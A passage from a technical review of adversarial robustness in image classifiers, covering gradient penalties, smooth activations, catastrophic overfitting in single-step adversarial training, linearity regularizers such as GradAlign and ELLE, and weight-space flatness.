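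FGSM training, the method most similar to the gradient penalty, collapsed on the same architecture. At epoch 57, the FGSM-trained network had 52% accuracy against FGSM but 9.8% against 100-step PGD. The network trained with the gradient penalty did not collapse in 100 epochs.

The result also held on CIFAR-10, though against a weak baseline. With an 18-layer network at 8/255, the penalty gave 77.7% clean accuracy and 39.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 69.8% and 42.1% for three-step adversarial training. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 that Croce and Hein tested beat that baseline on both measures.

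Although the penalty targets only the slope, it flattened the loss on clean images as much as adversarial training did, so the Swin result can't be attributed to slope alone.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) penalizes the network's response along a small set of directions, recomputed at each training step, without differentiating with respect to the input. For inputs of 784 values, removing seven such directions from the perturbations eliminated about two thirds of their adversarial effect, while removing seven random directions changed it very little. Training took the equivalent of 2.8 PGD steps per epoch. Multi-step adversarial training remained substantially better at large radii, as on ImageNet.

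### Why the activation function mattered

Earlier researchers had tried nearly the same objective and got much worse results. Rodríguez-Muñoz's team suspected that ReLUs were the reason. Earlier work had also blamed ReLUs but had not measured their effect. Swin Transformers instead use GeLU, a smooth function shaped much like a ReLU.

To test this, they replaced the ReLUs in one copy of a pre-trained ResNet-50 with GeLUs and in another with SiLUs. The swap reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they retrained both networks for three epochs, along with the ReLU original. They then trained copies of all three for 50 epochs, either with the gradient penalty or with three-step adversarial training. They froze the running statistics of the batch normalization layers to isolate the effect of the activation. The AutoAttack radius was 4/255.

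| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GeLU improved adversarial training by one point and the gradient penalty by 23 points. With a smooth activation, the penalty came within three points of adversarial training on an architecture from 2015, so the Swin result does not depend on using a transformer.

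Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain this as a failure of optimization. The penalty is a function of the input gradient, and in a ReLU network that gradient jumps as the weights change, so nothing guarantees that gradient descent will lower the penalty. A network with one input and one hidden unit shows the difficulty:

f(x) = a · max(0, wx + b)

The slope is aw at inputs where the unit is on and 0 where it is off. Lowering b switches the unit off for some of the training inputs and so lowers the average slope. But at almost every input, a tiny change in b leaves the slope unchanged, so double backpropagation computes a derivative of zero with respect to b. The method therefore can't use b to lower the slope and can only shrink a and w, which also shrinks the output. A smooth unit doesn't have this problem, because its slope changes gradually with b. In a deep network, the computed derivative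 with respect to b is generally not zero, since the class probabilities also depend on b, but it still omits the effect of units switching on or off.

Networks that solve differential equations have a similar difficulty, because their training loss also contains input derivatives. *On the failure of ReLU activation for physics-informed machine learning* (2025) started a ReLU network near the correct solution and trained it with gradients from automatic differentiation. The updates moved it to the same wrong solution it had reached before. The paper attributes the failure to inaccurate gradients, but adds that the loss of a ReLU network is so rough that ReLU would be a poor choice even with accurate ones.

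The incomplete derivative doesn't always prevent training. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, analysed the discontinuous loss surfaces that ReLU networks have under such penalties and argued that the discontinuities are not a big problem in practice. CURE also differentiates through input gradients, yet it raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18, which normally has ReLUs, without ruining its clean accuracy. The incomplete derivative may do more harm when the penalty is strong, as it has to be to match adversarial training on ImageNet.

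A different explanation comes from Finlay and Oberman's bound. The slope at an image limits how much a perturbation can raise the loss only if the loss stays close to its linear prediction nearby. In a ReLU network, the gradient at an image describes one flat facet and doesn't limit the slope of the next. In a smooth network, each unit's slope changes gradually, so the gradient at the image also gives some information about the slope slightly further away.

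The ResNet-50's results favor the explanation based on optimization. Its clean accuracy fell to 17% under the penalty, so it mostly failed to learn the task. Of the images it did classify correctly, 40% survived AutoAttack, not far below the 50% of the GeLU network and the 53% of the adversarially trained ReLU network. If the only problem were that a ReLU network can have steep slopes next to its training images, the penalty would have been easy to satisfy. The network would have stayed accurate on clean images, with a small gradient there, and failed against multi-step attacks.

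Finlay and Oberman's results suggest the same. Their finite-difference method accounts for units that switch between x and x + hd, which double backpropagation misses. Their ReLU networks kept 91% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and had some robustness at 8/255. But they used a different dataset, form of penalty and penalty strength, and they did not compare their method with double backpropagation at the same strength. Training a ReLU ResNet-50 on ImageNet with finite differences and the same penalty weight would be a more direct test.

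The second explanation fits weaker penalties better. The networks of Ross and Doshi-Velez stayed accurate and had small gradients, but were vulnerable to attacks crafted against them. It also fits the remaining gap on the Swin Transformer, where the curvature of the penalized network rose sharply just outside the clean image. A smooth activation may therefore help both by making the penalty trainable and by making the slope at a point more informative about its surroundings. The ResNet-50 experiment doesn't show how much each effect contributes, because all three activations shared one penalty weight and the team published no slopes or curvatures for these networks. A weaker penalty might have preserved some of the ReLU network's accuracy.

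Even with smooth activations, performance crashed in the same way without an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, or with too high an initial learning rate. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that this may be another reason why earlier attempts failed. Their findings are also relevant to LLR, whose penalty contains the input gradient too. Qin and colleagues trained it with softplus units, while Yang and colleagues, whose version fell far short, mention no such change. Standard ReLUs now seem a more plausible cause of that failure.

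Smooth activations may not be the only remedy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) studies a related problem, how to keep an attacker from changing the maps that show which pixels mattered for a prediction. It compares methods on robustness, accuracy, training time and design constraints. The method that ranked best overall, ICR, reached competitive robustness regardless of the activation function.

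### What adversarial training still does differently

Since averages barely distinguish the two robust Swin Transformers on clean images, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues searched the gradients for finer differences and found two.

The first difference concerns clean images that the network misclassifies. In the adversarially trained network, nearly all of these have large gradients, so the distribution of gradient norms over all images has two separate peaks. The penalized network has many misclassified images with small gradients, and its distribution does not split this way. This is probably because the penalty applies to every training image, including misclassified ones, whereas adversarial training does not explicitly penalize the gradient at those images. Reducing the gradient at a misclassified image cannot improve robust accuracy, because the answer is already wrong. If so, part of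 the penalty is wasted, and one that ignored misclassified images might do better, but the team did not report trying this.

The second difference is that the adversarially trained network's gradients have more entries that are almost zero, and nearly all of the extra ones are in the green channel. The team wondered whether this is because camera sensors usually sample green more densely than red or blue, but they could not test the idea without unprocessed photographs. They tried to force the pattern by doubling the penalty on the green channel, but clean accuracy fell from 77.74% to 77.38% and robust accuracy from 51.66% to 51.38%.

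The penalty worked better when it was applied to perturbed images. Applying it to images with added Gaussian noise raised robust accuracy only from 51.66% to 52.04% after ten further epochs. Random noise is a poor approximation of an attack, so this small gain is weak evidence about how much the neighbourhood matters. Applying the penalty to PGD images, starting from the adversarially trained network, slightly raised robust accuracy from 56.12% to 56.49% after one epoch, but this uses the attack that the penalty was meant to avoid.

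### Gradients that follow the edges

Robust networks also differ from ordinary ones in how their input gradients look when plotted as images. An ordinary network's gradient looks like noise, while a robust network's looks like a recognizable sketch of the photograph. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, call this alignment with human perception remarkable in networks trained only to classify, and attribute it to robustness against changes that lead away from natural images.

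Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured this resemblance. For each pixel, they computed the strength of the local edge, which is the squared horizontal change in brightness plus the squared vertical change. They correlated the logarithm of edge strength with the logarithm of the gradient's size at that pixel. The average correlation was −0.45 for the ordinary Swin Transformer and +0.56 for both robust ones. The ordinary network is most sensitive in flat areas such as sky, while the robust ones are most sensitive along outlines.

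They then tested whether this trait could produce robustness, as CURE had done for flatness. Their penalty encourages a high cosine similarity between the edge map and the gradient of one logit. The logit's class is drawn at random, with a preference for classes to which the network assigns high probability. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so the penalty does not limit the gradient's length. After 128 epochs, the network had 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% under AutoAttack at 4/255, about 62% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training.

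The team take this as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. Their own failed variants are a reason for caution, because they show that resemblance to the image is not enough. Training failed entirely when they aligned the gradient of the loss with the edges. When they aligned the absolute size of the gradient with the edges, the network trained and its gradients looked like the image, but it was not robust. The gradients had the right size at each pixel, but their signs flipped rapidly from one pixel to the next.

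The successful version may also lower the slope that matters without mentioning it. Suppose the alignment were perfect, so that the gradient of every likely class's logit is a positive multiple of the same edge map e, with lengths c₁, c₂ and so on. A prediction changes when one logit overtakes another, and the gradient of the difference between two logits is

(c₁ − c₂) e

Two long gradients that point the same way mostly cancel when one is subtracted from the other. The penalty could therefore make the classes' scores rise and fall together, so their order would be hard to change even if each score stayed steep. This is a conjecture, because the paper reports neither gradient norms nor curvature for the edge-aligned network. Measuring the slope of the logit differences would show whether edge alignment improves robustness in a separate way or by making the network less steep.

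## Local linearity and the collapse of single-step adversarial training

FGSM training had already failed on many smaller networks in the same way it failed on the Swin Transformer at epoch 57. Training on one-step attacks often works for a while. Then, within about an epoch, the network loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks while its accuracy against the one-step attack rises sharply. Eric Wong and co-authors named this failure "catastrophic overfitting" in 2020.

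The collapse helps explain why adversarial training works, because a one-step attack reliably finds the worst perturbation only if the loss is nearly linear within the radius. Training on that attack lowers the loss at a single point near each image. The network can do this by becoming robust, or by curving its loss surface so that the attack reaches a point where the loss is low.

### From 40% to zero within an epoch

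Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255 for 30 epochs. They tracked local linearity on test images by measuring gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the perturbation radius. It is 1 if the loss is linear there and near 0 if the two gradients are almost perpendicular. Training collapsed around epoch 23.

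| On test images | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so the one-step attack was almost as strong as the multi-step one.

The network started out roughly locally linear. Its gradient alignment was 0.85 with random initial weights, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that for a very wide one-layer network it is at least 0.5 at initialization. FGSM is therefore a good attack early in training, and later training makes it a bad one.

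Catastrophic overfitting destroys robustness to multi-step attacks on both training and test images, whereas robust overfitting leaves a network robust on its training images.

### Why a random start only delays the collapse

As a remedy, Wong and co-authors had proposed moving each image to a random point within the radius, taking the FGSM step from there and clipping the result back to the permitted region. They suggested this worked by making the attacked images more diverse, since plain FGSM always changes every pixel value by exactly ε.

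Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training worked up to a radius of 6/255. Adding a random start extended this only to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. They also tested the diversity explanation by running ten-step PGD training with every perturbation pushed out to a corner of the permitted region, where each pixel value changes by exactly ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so perturbations inside the region are not necessary.

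Their own explanation is that the random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. Clipping removes part of the step, and with the 1.25ε step that Wong and co-authors recommended, the typical perturbation is about 0.89 times as long in ℓ2 norm as a plain FGSM perturbation. At ε = 8/255, this matches an FGSM step of about 7/255. Since the quadratic term in the loss grows with the square of the length, a shorter step is more likely to stay where the linear prediction is accurate. To check this, they trained with FGSM steps of 7/255 without a random start, stopping each run before any collapse. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for the full FGSM step.

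### How one filter can break linearity

Deep networks are hard to inspect, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. After the collapse, one filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, and its weights had grown far larger than those of the other three. The Laplace filter is an edge detector that subtracts the average of the neighbouring pixels from each pixel. Setting the filter that had changed to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, close to its value before the collapse.

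The filter's effect on the gradient is easy to calculate. Suppose the network had only this filter, followed by a ReLU at each image patch. The gradient at a patch is then a fixed multiple of the filter if the unit is on, and zero if it is off. If every patch has the same outgoing weight, the gradient alignment between an image and a noisy copy is

(patches on in both) / √(patches on in the image × patches on in the copy)

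In smooth parts of an image, the output of the Laplace filter plus its bias is slightly negative, so most units are off. Random noise makes neighbouring pixels differ, which switches on nearly half of the units. If 4 of 100 patches are on in the image, 50 in the noisy copy and 2 in both, the alignment is 2/√(4 × 50), or about 0.14. The filter is the same in both cases, so the alignment is low only because different units are active.

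Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks, so they looked for a penalty that would apply to the whole network.

### GradAlign

Their penalty, GradAlign, is the amount by which gradient alignment falls short of 1:

1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η))

where η is a random perturbation within the radius. Training minimizes the FGSM loss plus a multiple of this term.

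GradAlign penalizes non-linearity more cleanly than CURE or a gradient penalty does, because its cosine depends only on the directions of the two gradients. Halving every gradient therefore leaves the penalty unchanged. The penalty is also zero for the two-class linear classifier, whose loss is curved but whose gradient points the same way everywhere. If the gradient keeps its direction throughout the region, the FGSM step reaches the highest loss there, even if the slope becomes steeper along the way. GradAlign therefore targets the kind of curvature that can make FGSM miss the highest loss.

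The table shows averages over five runs on CIFAR-10. Each network faced 50-step PGD with ten restarts at the radius used in training.

| Training | Clean, 8/255 | Attacked, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Attacked, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02% | 73.76% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 84.32% | 45.10% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM and gradient penalty | 77.47% | 46.69% | 56.44% | 13.64% |
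| FGSM and CURE penalty | 80.20% | 47.25% | 62.39% | 25.38% |
| FGSM and GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 82.15% | 48.43% | 68.65% | 9.92% |
| PGD, 2 steps, and GradAlign | 81.16% | 47.76% | 61.38% | 29.80% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

At 8/255, all three penalties prevented the collapse and gave similar results. At 16/255, robust accuracy with the gradient penalty varied widely between runs, while GradAlign and CURE were stable. GradAlign also prevented the collapse at 32/255, but clean accuracy there was only 23%. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy with GradAlign fell to 44.54% at 8/255 and 20.56% at 16/255, and robust accuracy with the random start fell to 42.80% at 8/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion chose the penalty weights on the test sets, which slightly favors their method.

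The two-step PGD results show that linearity helps only when the attack would otherwise fail. At 16/255, two-step training collapsed in some runs, and GradAlign raised its average accuracy by 20 points. At 8/255 it did not collapse, and GradAlign made no real difference. On ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255, FGSM training did not collapse either, and GradAlign changed robust accuracy by less than a point. If linearity made networks robust directly, it should have helped in these cases too, unless the attacks had already produced as much linearity as was useful.

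The two-step result also weakens one argument for LLR. Qin and colleagues compared their two-step penalty with two-step adversarial training that ended with no robustness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion avoided that failure at the same radius without a penalty, though on a smaller network. They attribute the difference mainly to the learning-rate schedule, which may act like early stopping, and to the choice of attack steps. Training with a two-step attack is therefore more fragile than training with a ten-step one, but it does not always fail.

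GradAlign makes training about three times as slow as plain FGSM, since it differentiates through two input gradients.

### Comparing losses instead of gradients

Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, removed most of this extra computation with a penalty they named ELLE. It starts from the definition of a linear function, whose value at a mixture of two points equals the same mixture of its values at those points. For each training image, the method

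1. draws two random points a and b within the radius;
2. draws a random mixing weight t between 0 and 1, and forms the point c = (1 − t)a + tb;
3. computes the penalty [ℓ(c) − (1 − t)ℓ(a) − tℓ(b)]².

Training adds a multiple of this penalty to the FGSM loss. The penalty contains loss values but no input gradients, so updating the weights doesn't require double backpropagation. On a CIFAR-10 network, training took 5.06 minutes with FGSM alone, 6.29 with ELLE and 15.89 with GradAlign. ELLE uses more memory because it adds three extra points per image.

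The link to curvature comes from expanding the loss around c. Let v = b − a, and let H be the input Hessian at c. The slope terms at a and b cancel because c lies between them in just the right proportion, which leaves

ℓ(c) − (1 − t)ℓ(a) − tℓ(b) ≈ −½ t(1 − t) vᵀHv

The penalty is therefore proportional to the square of the curvature along the line between two random points. To this order, it has no slope term, whereas LLR penalizes the slope explicitly. In a ReLU network, the penalty also responds to kinks that the Hessian misses, because the two points are a finite distance apart, typically about 1.4 in ℓ2 norm at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

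ELLE's results depend on the penalty weight. The collapse still happened with a small weight, and a very large one reduced robust accuracy at small radii. An adaptive version, ELLE-A, therefore leaves the penalty off until the measured non-linearity is more than two standard deviations above its average so far, then switches it on at full strength and lets it fade. Both versions also avoid a weakness of GradAlign's cosine measure. In runs at 26/255 with a large GradAlign weight, the networks came to give every image the same output. Such a network is perfectly linear, yet its gradient misalignment rose to 1 because the direction of a nearly zero gradient is essentially arbitrary.

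### Scores under the same attack

Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained networks of the same architecture on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs and tested them with AutoAttack. Their comparison includes N-FGSM, a 2022 method by Pau de Jorge and co-authors that has no linearity term. N-FGSM adds random noise of up to twice the radius to each pixel value before the FGSM step and does not clip the result.

| Radius | GradAlign | ELLE | ELLE-A | N-FGSM | N-FGSM and ELLE-A | PGD, 10 steps |
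|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 44.66% | 42.78% | 44.32% | 44.81% | 45.05% | 46.95% |
| 12/255 | 28.63% | 27.13% | 28.17% | 30.56% | 30.61% | 33.55% |
| 16/255 | 17.46% | 18.28% | 18.03% | 20.59% | 20.48% | 24.77% |
| 26/255 | 10.00% | 11.71% | 12.25% | 10.96% | 12.03% | 14.42% |

Up to 16/255, the method without a linearity penalty matched the robustness of the methods with one or exceeded it by up to three points. Adding ELLE-A to it changed little. The bottom row is less informative, because a network that always predicts the same class scores 10% on CIFAR-10.

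The case for a penalty is stronger in long runs. After 200 epochs of training a wide residual network, N-FGSM had robust accuracies of 41.86%, 13.75% and 0.00% under 20-step PGD at 8/255, 16/255 and 26/255, while ELLE, which adds a local-linearity penalty, had 39.41%, 18.82% and 14.25%. ELLE was therefore about two and a half points worse at 8/255 but better at the two larger perturbation sizes, and it avoided N-FGSM's complete loss of robustness at 26/255. On ImageNet, adding ELLE-A to N-FGSM raised accuracy under PGD from 13.32% to 14.58% at 8/255 but lowered it from 44.54% to 42.20% at 2/255.

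Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, made a bolder claim for a related penalty. Their method, SEAT, penalizes the gap between the loss at an attacked image and its linear prediction. A version that also stops the training loss from falling below a set floor reached 50.9% under 50-step PGD at 8/255, which they say matches ten-step training at 3% of the computation. Two things inflate this comparison:

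- *The attack.* Under AutoAttack, the network's accuracy dropped to 45.8%, slightly below the 46.4% of a network trained with ten-step TRADES. TRADES had trailed SEAT under PGD, with 49.0%.
- *The training length.* SEAT ran for 30 epochs and TRADES for 100. Per epoch, SEAT took 11% of the time.

Without the loss floor, SEAT had 44.3% under AutoAttack, nearly the same as the 44.1% that Li and Yu measured for GradAlign.

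### Changing the step instead of the loss surface

N-FGSM is hard to reconcile with the idea that short perturbations prevent the collapse, because with step size ε its noise makes its perturbations typically about 1.5 times as long as those of plain FGSM. The noise may prevent the collapse by discouraging filters like the one in the four-filter network. A filter that amplifies random noise makes the network erratic on noisy images, which N-FGSM constantly trains on. This would keep the loss linear without penalizing non-linearity. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found some support for this, since ELLE-A switched its penalty on less often when they combined it with N-FGSM. When N-FGSM collapsed in long runs, their measure of non-linearity jumped at the same time.

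Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, prevent the collapse with neither noise nor a penalty. They change the shape of the step. FGSM moves every pixel value by ε, including those where the gradient is almost zero. Under an ℓp limit, the best single step on a linear loss changes pixel value i by

ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1)

where 1/p + 1/q = 1. With p = 2 this is a step along the gradient, and as p grows it approaches FGSM. On CIFAR-10, training with p of 32 or more only delayed the collapse, while smaller values prevented it but gave less robustness. Mehouachi and Jabari therefore adjust p to how concentrated the gradient is. They measure concentration by (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)², which is roughly the number of pixel values that contribute to the gradient. If 300 of the 3,072 values contribute equally and the rest hardly at all, the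 cosine between the FGSM step and the gradient is only 0.31. They hypothesize that the collapse occurs when such concentrated gradients meet an ℓ∞ step.

Their starting point was that training collapsed under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 but not under an ℓ2 limit of 32/255. The first limit allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74 and the second only 0.125, so the contrast may be due to size as much as to shape. Size also confounds the choice of p. With p = 32 and the same ε, a perturbation is at most 78% as long as an FGSM one, which by itself improves the linear approximation. Their theory also involves normalized curvature, since the bound on how fast repeated attack steps converge depends on ‖H‖/‖g‖. Their method has no explicit linearity term, but it may still rely on local linearity.

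*SORA*, a 2026 paper, starts from how a collapsed network responds to FGSM steps of different sizes. One such network had high accuracy at a step of 6/255 but much lower accuracy at 2/255, and the pattern reversed for steps in the opposite direction. The paper calls this epsilon overfitting. The network has a low loss at the distance where training places its attacked images but a high loss at some shorter distances, where PGD can stop.

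The method in *SORA* therefore varies the step. It tracks v, a running average of the slope along the attack direction at the attacked image, relative to the slope at the starting point. On a straight loss v is 1. The largest permitted step is

α\* = min(α_max, α₀ / (1 − v))

where α₀ is a base step. If the loss is quadratic and v comes from a step of α₀, then α₀/(1 − v) is the distance at which the slope reaches zero and the loss peaks. A slope that has fallen by half gives a step of 2α₀, and one that has reversed gives a step below α₀. The step for each pixel value is then drawn at random between 0 and α\*. Training already computes both gradients, so this takes almost no extra time. The paper reports robustness that matches or exceeds that of earlier single-step methods, with higher clean accuracy.

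The loss function can also be changed, as You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, do. The cross-entropy loss is convex in the logits, and its second derivative there is at most ½. If Δ is the change in the logits that a perturbation causes, p the vector of class probabilities at the clean image and y the vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, then

ℓ(x + δ) ≤ ℓ(x) + (p − y)·Δ + ¼‖Δ‖²

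You and Lee minimize the right-hand side in place of the loss on attacked images. They report that adding it to existing single-step methods improves robustness, and they attribute the gain to a smoother loss surface. The bound holds only for the perturbation the attack supplies, so on its own it gives no protection against a worse one. But its last term penalizes a large change in the logits in either direction. Suppose two logits are 2 and −2 at the clean image and the attack moves them to 4 and −4, making the network more confident in the correct answer. The loss falls from 0.018 to 0.0003, while the bound is 1.95. Ordinary FGSM training rewards this kind of change, which *SORA* associates with the collapse. Training on the bound discourages it. This may be part of why the bound helps, though You and Lee give a different explanation.

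### Cause or symptom

A collapsed network must have a non-linear loss, because PGD could not beat FGSM on a linear one. The bound 2ℓ(x) + 2γ on the attacked loss implies the same for any image with a low clean loss on which an attack still succeeds. We should therefore expect non-linearity to appear with the collapse, and every penalty strong enough to keep the loss linear to prevent it, so neither observation shows what starts the collapse.

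Timing also does not show whether non-linearity causes the collapse. In a run described in *SORA*, two measures of gradient alignment began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. This would be expected if non-linearity caused the collapse, but also if alignment were a more sensitive measure than accuracy of a process already under way. Li and Yu, who saw the linearity error jump as robust accuracy fell, conclude only that the two are probably correlated.

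Other evidence suggests that the loss can become less linear without a collapse. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) reports from experiments on a simple network that high local linearity may be enough to prevent the collapse but is not necessary. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ImageNet runs at 2/255 and 4/255, gradient alignment declined gradually, as it does in PGD training, without the sudden drop that accompanies the collapse, and the networks stayed robust.

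Changing the training data can induce the collapse even when the training method stays the same. Guillermo Ortiz-Jimenez and co-authors (2023) added patterns to the training images that help a network identify the class but are too weak to survive an attack, so a network that relies on them alone cannot be robust. FGSM training then collapsed at much smaller radii than on the original images, even though the loss surface was smooth at the start of training. They argue that these easy features lead the network to learn a shortcut.

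These findings fit together if non-linearity is how the network fails and not the original reason. FGSM training rewards a low loss at one point per image. Easy but fragile features let the network lower that loss further than robust features would, provided that the attack does not disrupt them. The network can meet this condition by bending the loss surface. A linearity penalty prevents this bending, while noise or a varied step makes it less useful by moving the point where training measures the loss. On this account, both groups of methods can work even if neither has identified the only cause.

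### Linearity without attacked images

All the single-step methods above train on attacked images, so we cannot tell from their success how much robustness linearity alone would produce. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested this in an appendix. On SVHN, they trained one network for 200 epochs on clean images with the ELLE penalty, one with both the penalty and FGSM images, and one in the ordinary way.

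The ordinary network had 0% accuracy under 20-step PGD at radii above 2/255. Training with the penalty alone gave some robustness, but accuracy at 12/255 was 5.07%, compared with 32.17% for the network that also trained on FGSM images. The team conclude that enforcing linearity uniformly around an image is not enough, and that training needs information about the direction of an attack.

This is close to the test missing from the CURE experiment, a curvature penalty along random directions. CURE reached 28.4% on SVHN at the same radius under 10-step PGD. The recipes and attacks differ, and the ELLE result comes from a single run, but the gap is large. The gap strengthens the suspicion that much of CURE's robustness comes from penalizing curvature along the direction a one-step attacker would choose.

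The weak result has two plausible explanations, and the experiment does not distinguish between them. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions has on average 1/3,072 of its squared length along any one eigenvector of the Hessian, so ELLE only weakly penalizes curvature in the few directions where the loss bends most. The network may therefore have stayed strongly curved in the directions that PGD follows. Alternatively, the loss may have become fairly linear but remained steep, since ELLE does not penalize the slope. Measuring the slope and curvature along the attack direction in the network trained without attacked images would show which explanation is right.

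## Flat regions where the model is confidently wrong

CURE, LLR and the later penalties flatten the loss as a function of the input. Much of the research on flatness instead concerns the loss as a function of the weights, with the image held fixed. A flat minimum is a set of trained weights around which this loss changes little. Researchers have long associated flat minima with better accuracy on new data, and some have hoped they would also make networks robust.

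Walter, Adilova and colleagues tested this hope in *The Uncanny Valley* (2024) by measuring weight-space flatness at each step of an attack. The attacks often ended in regions that were very flat by this measure, where the network was confident in the wrong class. The same four researchers developed the theory in a later paper (ICLR 2026).

### From a shifted input to shifted weights

Their theory splits a network into a feature extractor φ, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a last layer, a matrix W with one row per class. The logits are Wφ(x). An attack on the image moves the features, and the moved features can be written as φ(x) + ΔAφ(x), where A is an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths, and Δ is the size of the move relative to the length of φ(x). Then

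W(φ(x) + ΔAφ(x)) = (W + ΔWA)φ(x)

Moving the features has the same effect on the logits as changing the last layer's weights by a fraction Δ. If the feature extractor stretches distances by at most a factor L, and the features have length at least r, then an input perturbation of ℓ2 length δ gives a Δ of at most Lδ/r. A bound on weight-space flatness can therefore limit how much the perturbation changes the loss.

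The measure of flatness comes from earlier work by Henning Petzka and co-authors. It multiplies the trace of the loss Hessian with respect to the last layer's weights by the squared norm of those weights. A low value means a flat loss, so Walter and colleagues call the quantity relative sharpness. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, give it in closed form for cross-entropy loss:

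κ = ‖W‖² · ‖φ(x)‖² · Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

The sum over classes measures the network's uncertainty. It is 0 when one class has all the probability, 0.5 when two classes split it evenly, and 0.9 when ten do. The correct label y doesn't appear in the formula, so relative sharpness is equally low for a confident correct answer and a confident error.

For the two-class linear classifier with rows w/2 and −w/2, κ equals the loss curvature in input space multiplied by ‖x‖², so flatness measured by κ nearly coincides with flatness in input space. In a deep network the two can differ, because κ does not measure how sharply the features respond to the image.

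### The local guarantee and its ceiling

Walter and colleagues count a perturbation as adversarial if it raises the loss by more than a tolerance τ, whether or not the label changes. For inputs of length at most 1, and weights that minimize the loss on the example, they bound the increase by

½(Lδ/r)²κ + (Lδ/r)³ · kmL³/24

where k is the number of classes and m the number of features. The second term covers what a second-order approximation leaves out. Setting the sum equal to τ and solving for δ gives a radius within which the loss is supposed to stay within the tolerance.

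Lowering κ increases this radius, but only up to a limit. Even at κ = 0, the radius is no larger than

(r/L) · (24τ/(kmL³))^(1/3)

In Walter and colleagues' bound, the radius approaches a finite limit as κ falls, so flatness gives local but not global robustness. They also state a scaling rule under which the radius grows without limit, but that rule comes from dividing a cubic equation by the wrong coefficient. With ten classes, 512 features, r = 1 and a tolerance of log 2, the limit is 0.15 if L is 1 and 0.0015 if L is 10. Trained networks usually have a large L, and Walter and colleagues say they do not intend the bound as a tight guarantee.

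They also claim that the loss must curve sharply at points away from the data for robustness to extend beyond this neighbourhood. They give no separate theorem for this, but the linear classifier shows why. The next table covers points along a line from an image at distance 2 from the boundary, for weights w of length 1 and for the same weights multiplied by ten.

| Position | Loss, w | Curvature, w | Loss, 10w | Slope, 10w | Curvature, 10w |
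|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the image | 0.127 | 0.105 | below 10⁻⁸ | below 10⁻⁷ | below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 before the boundary | 0.313 | 0.197 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| At the boundary | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 5 | 25 |
| 1 past the boundary | 1.313 | 0.197 | 10.0 | 10 | 0.005 |

The loss is log 2 at the decision boundary, whatever the scale of the weights. If the loss stays near zero for most of the distance from an input to the boundary, it has to rise over the short distance that remains, so the curvature is high there. Both robust and fragile networks can have a loss with this shape.

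Walter and colleagues saw the same shape in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They multiplied its last-layer weights by factors between 0.25 and 50 without retraining, then followed a weak ℓ2 attack of 25 steps of size 0.001. At a factor of 50, the loss on a typical image stayed almost constant, then rose sharply at what they call the take-off point. The flat stretch before that point was wider for images with lower relative sharpness at the start, though the relationship was weaker on CIFAR-100. Since rescaling changes no predictions, a wider flat stretch in a rescaled network doesn't mean that errors are further away.

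### Following attacks into the flat region

In their 2024 experiments, Walter and colleagues trained four architectures (ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-4, DenseNet-121 and VGG-11) normally on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. They attacked each network with ten-step PGD at 8/255 and computed relative sharpness at every intermediate image. On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose until about the third step and then fell almost to zero, while the loss on the correct label kept climbing until it levelled off. Plots of the unnormalized average sharpness run up to about 150 for CIFAR-10 and 3,000 for CIFAR-100. The clean CIFAR-100 images were already in fairly sharp regions. On both datasets, the attacks on every architecture ended in the flat region, which Walter and colleagues named the uncanny valley.

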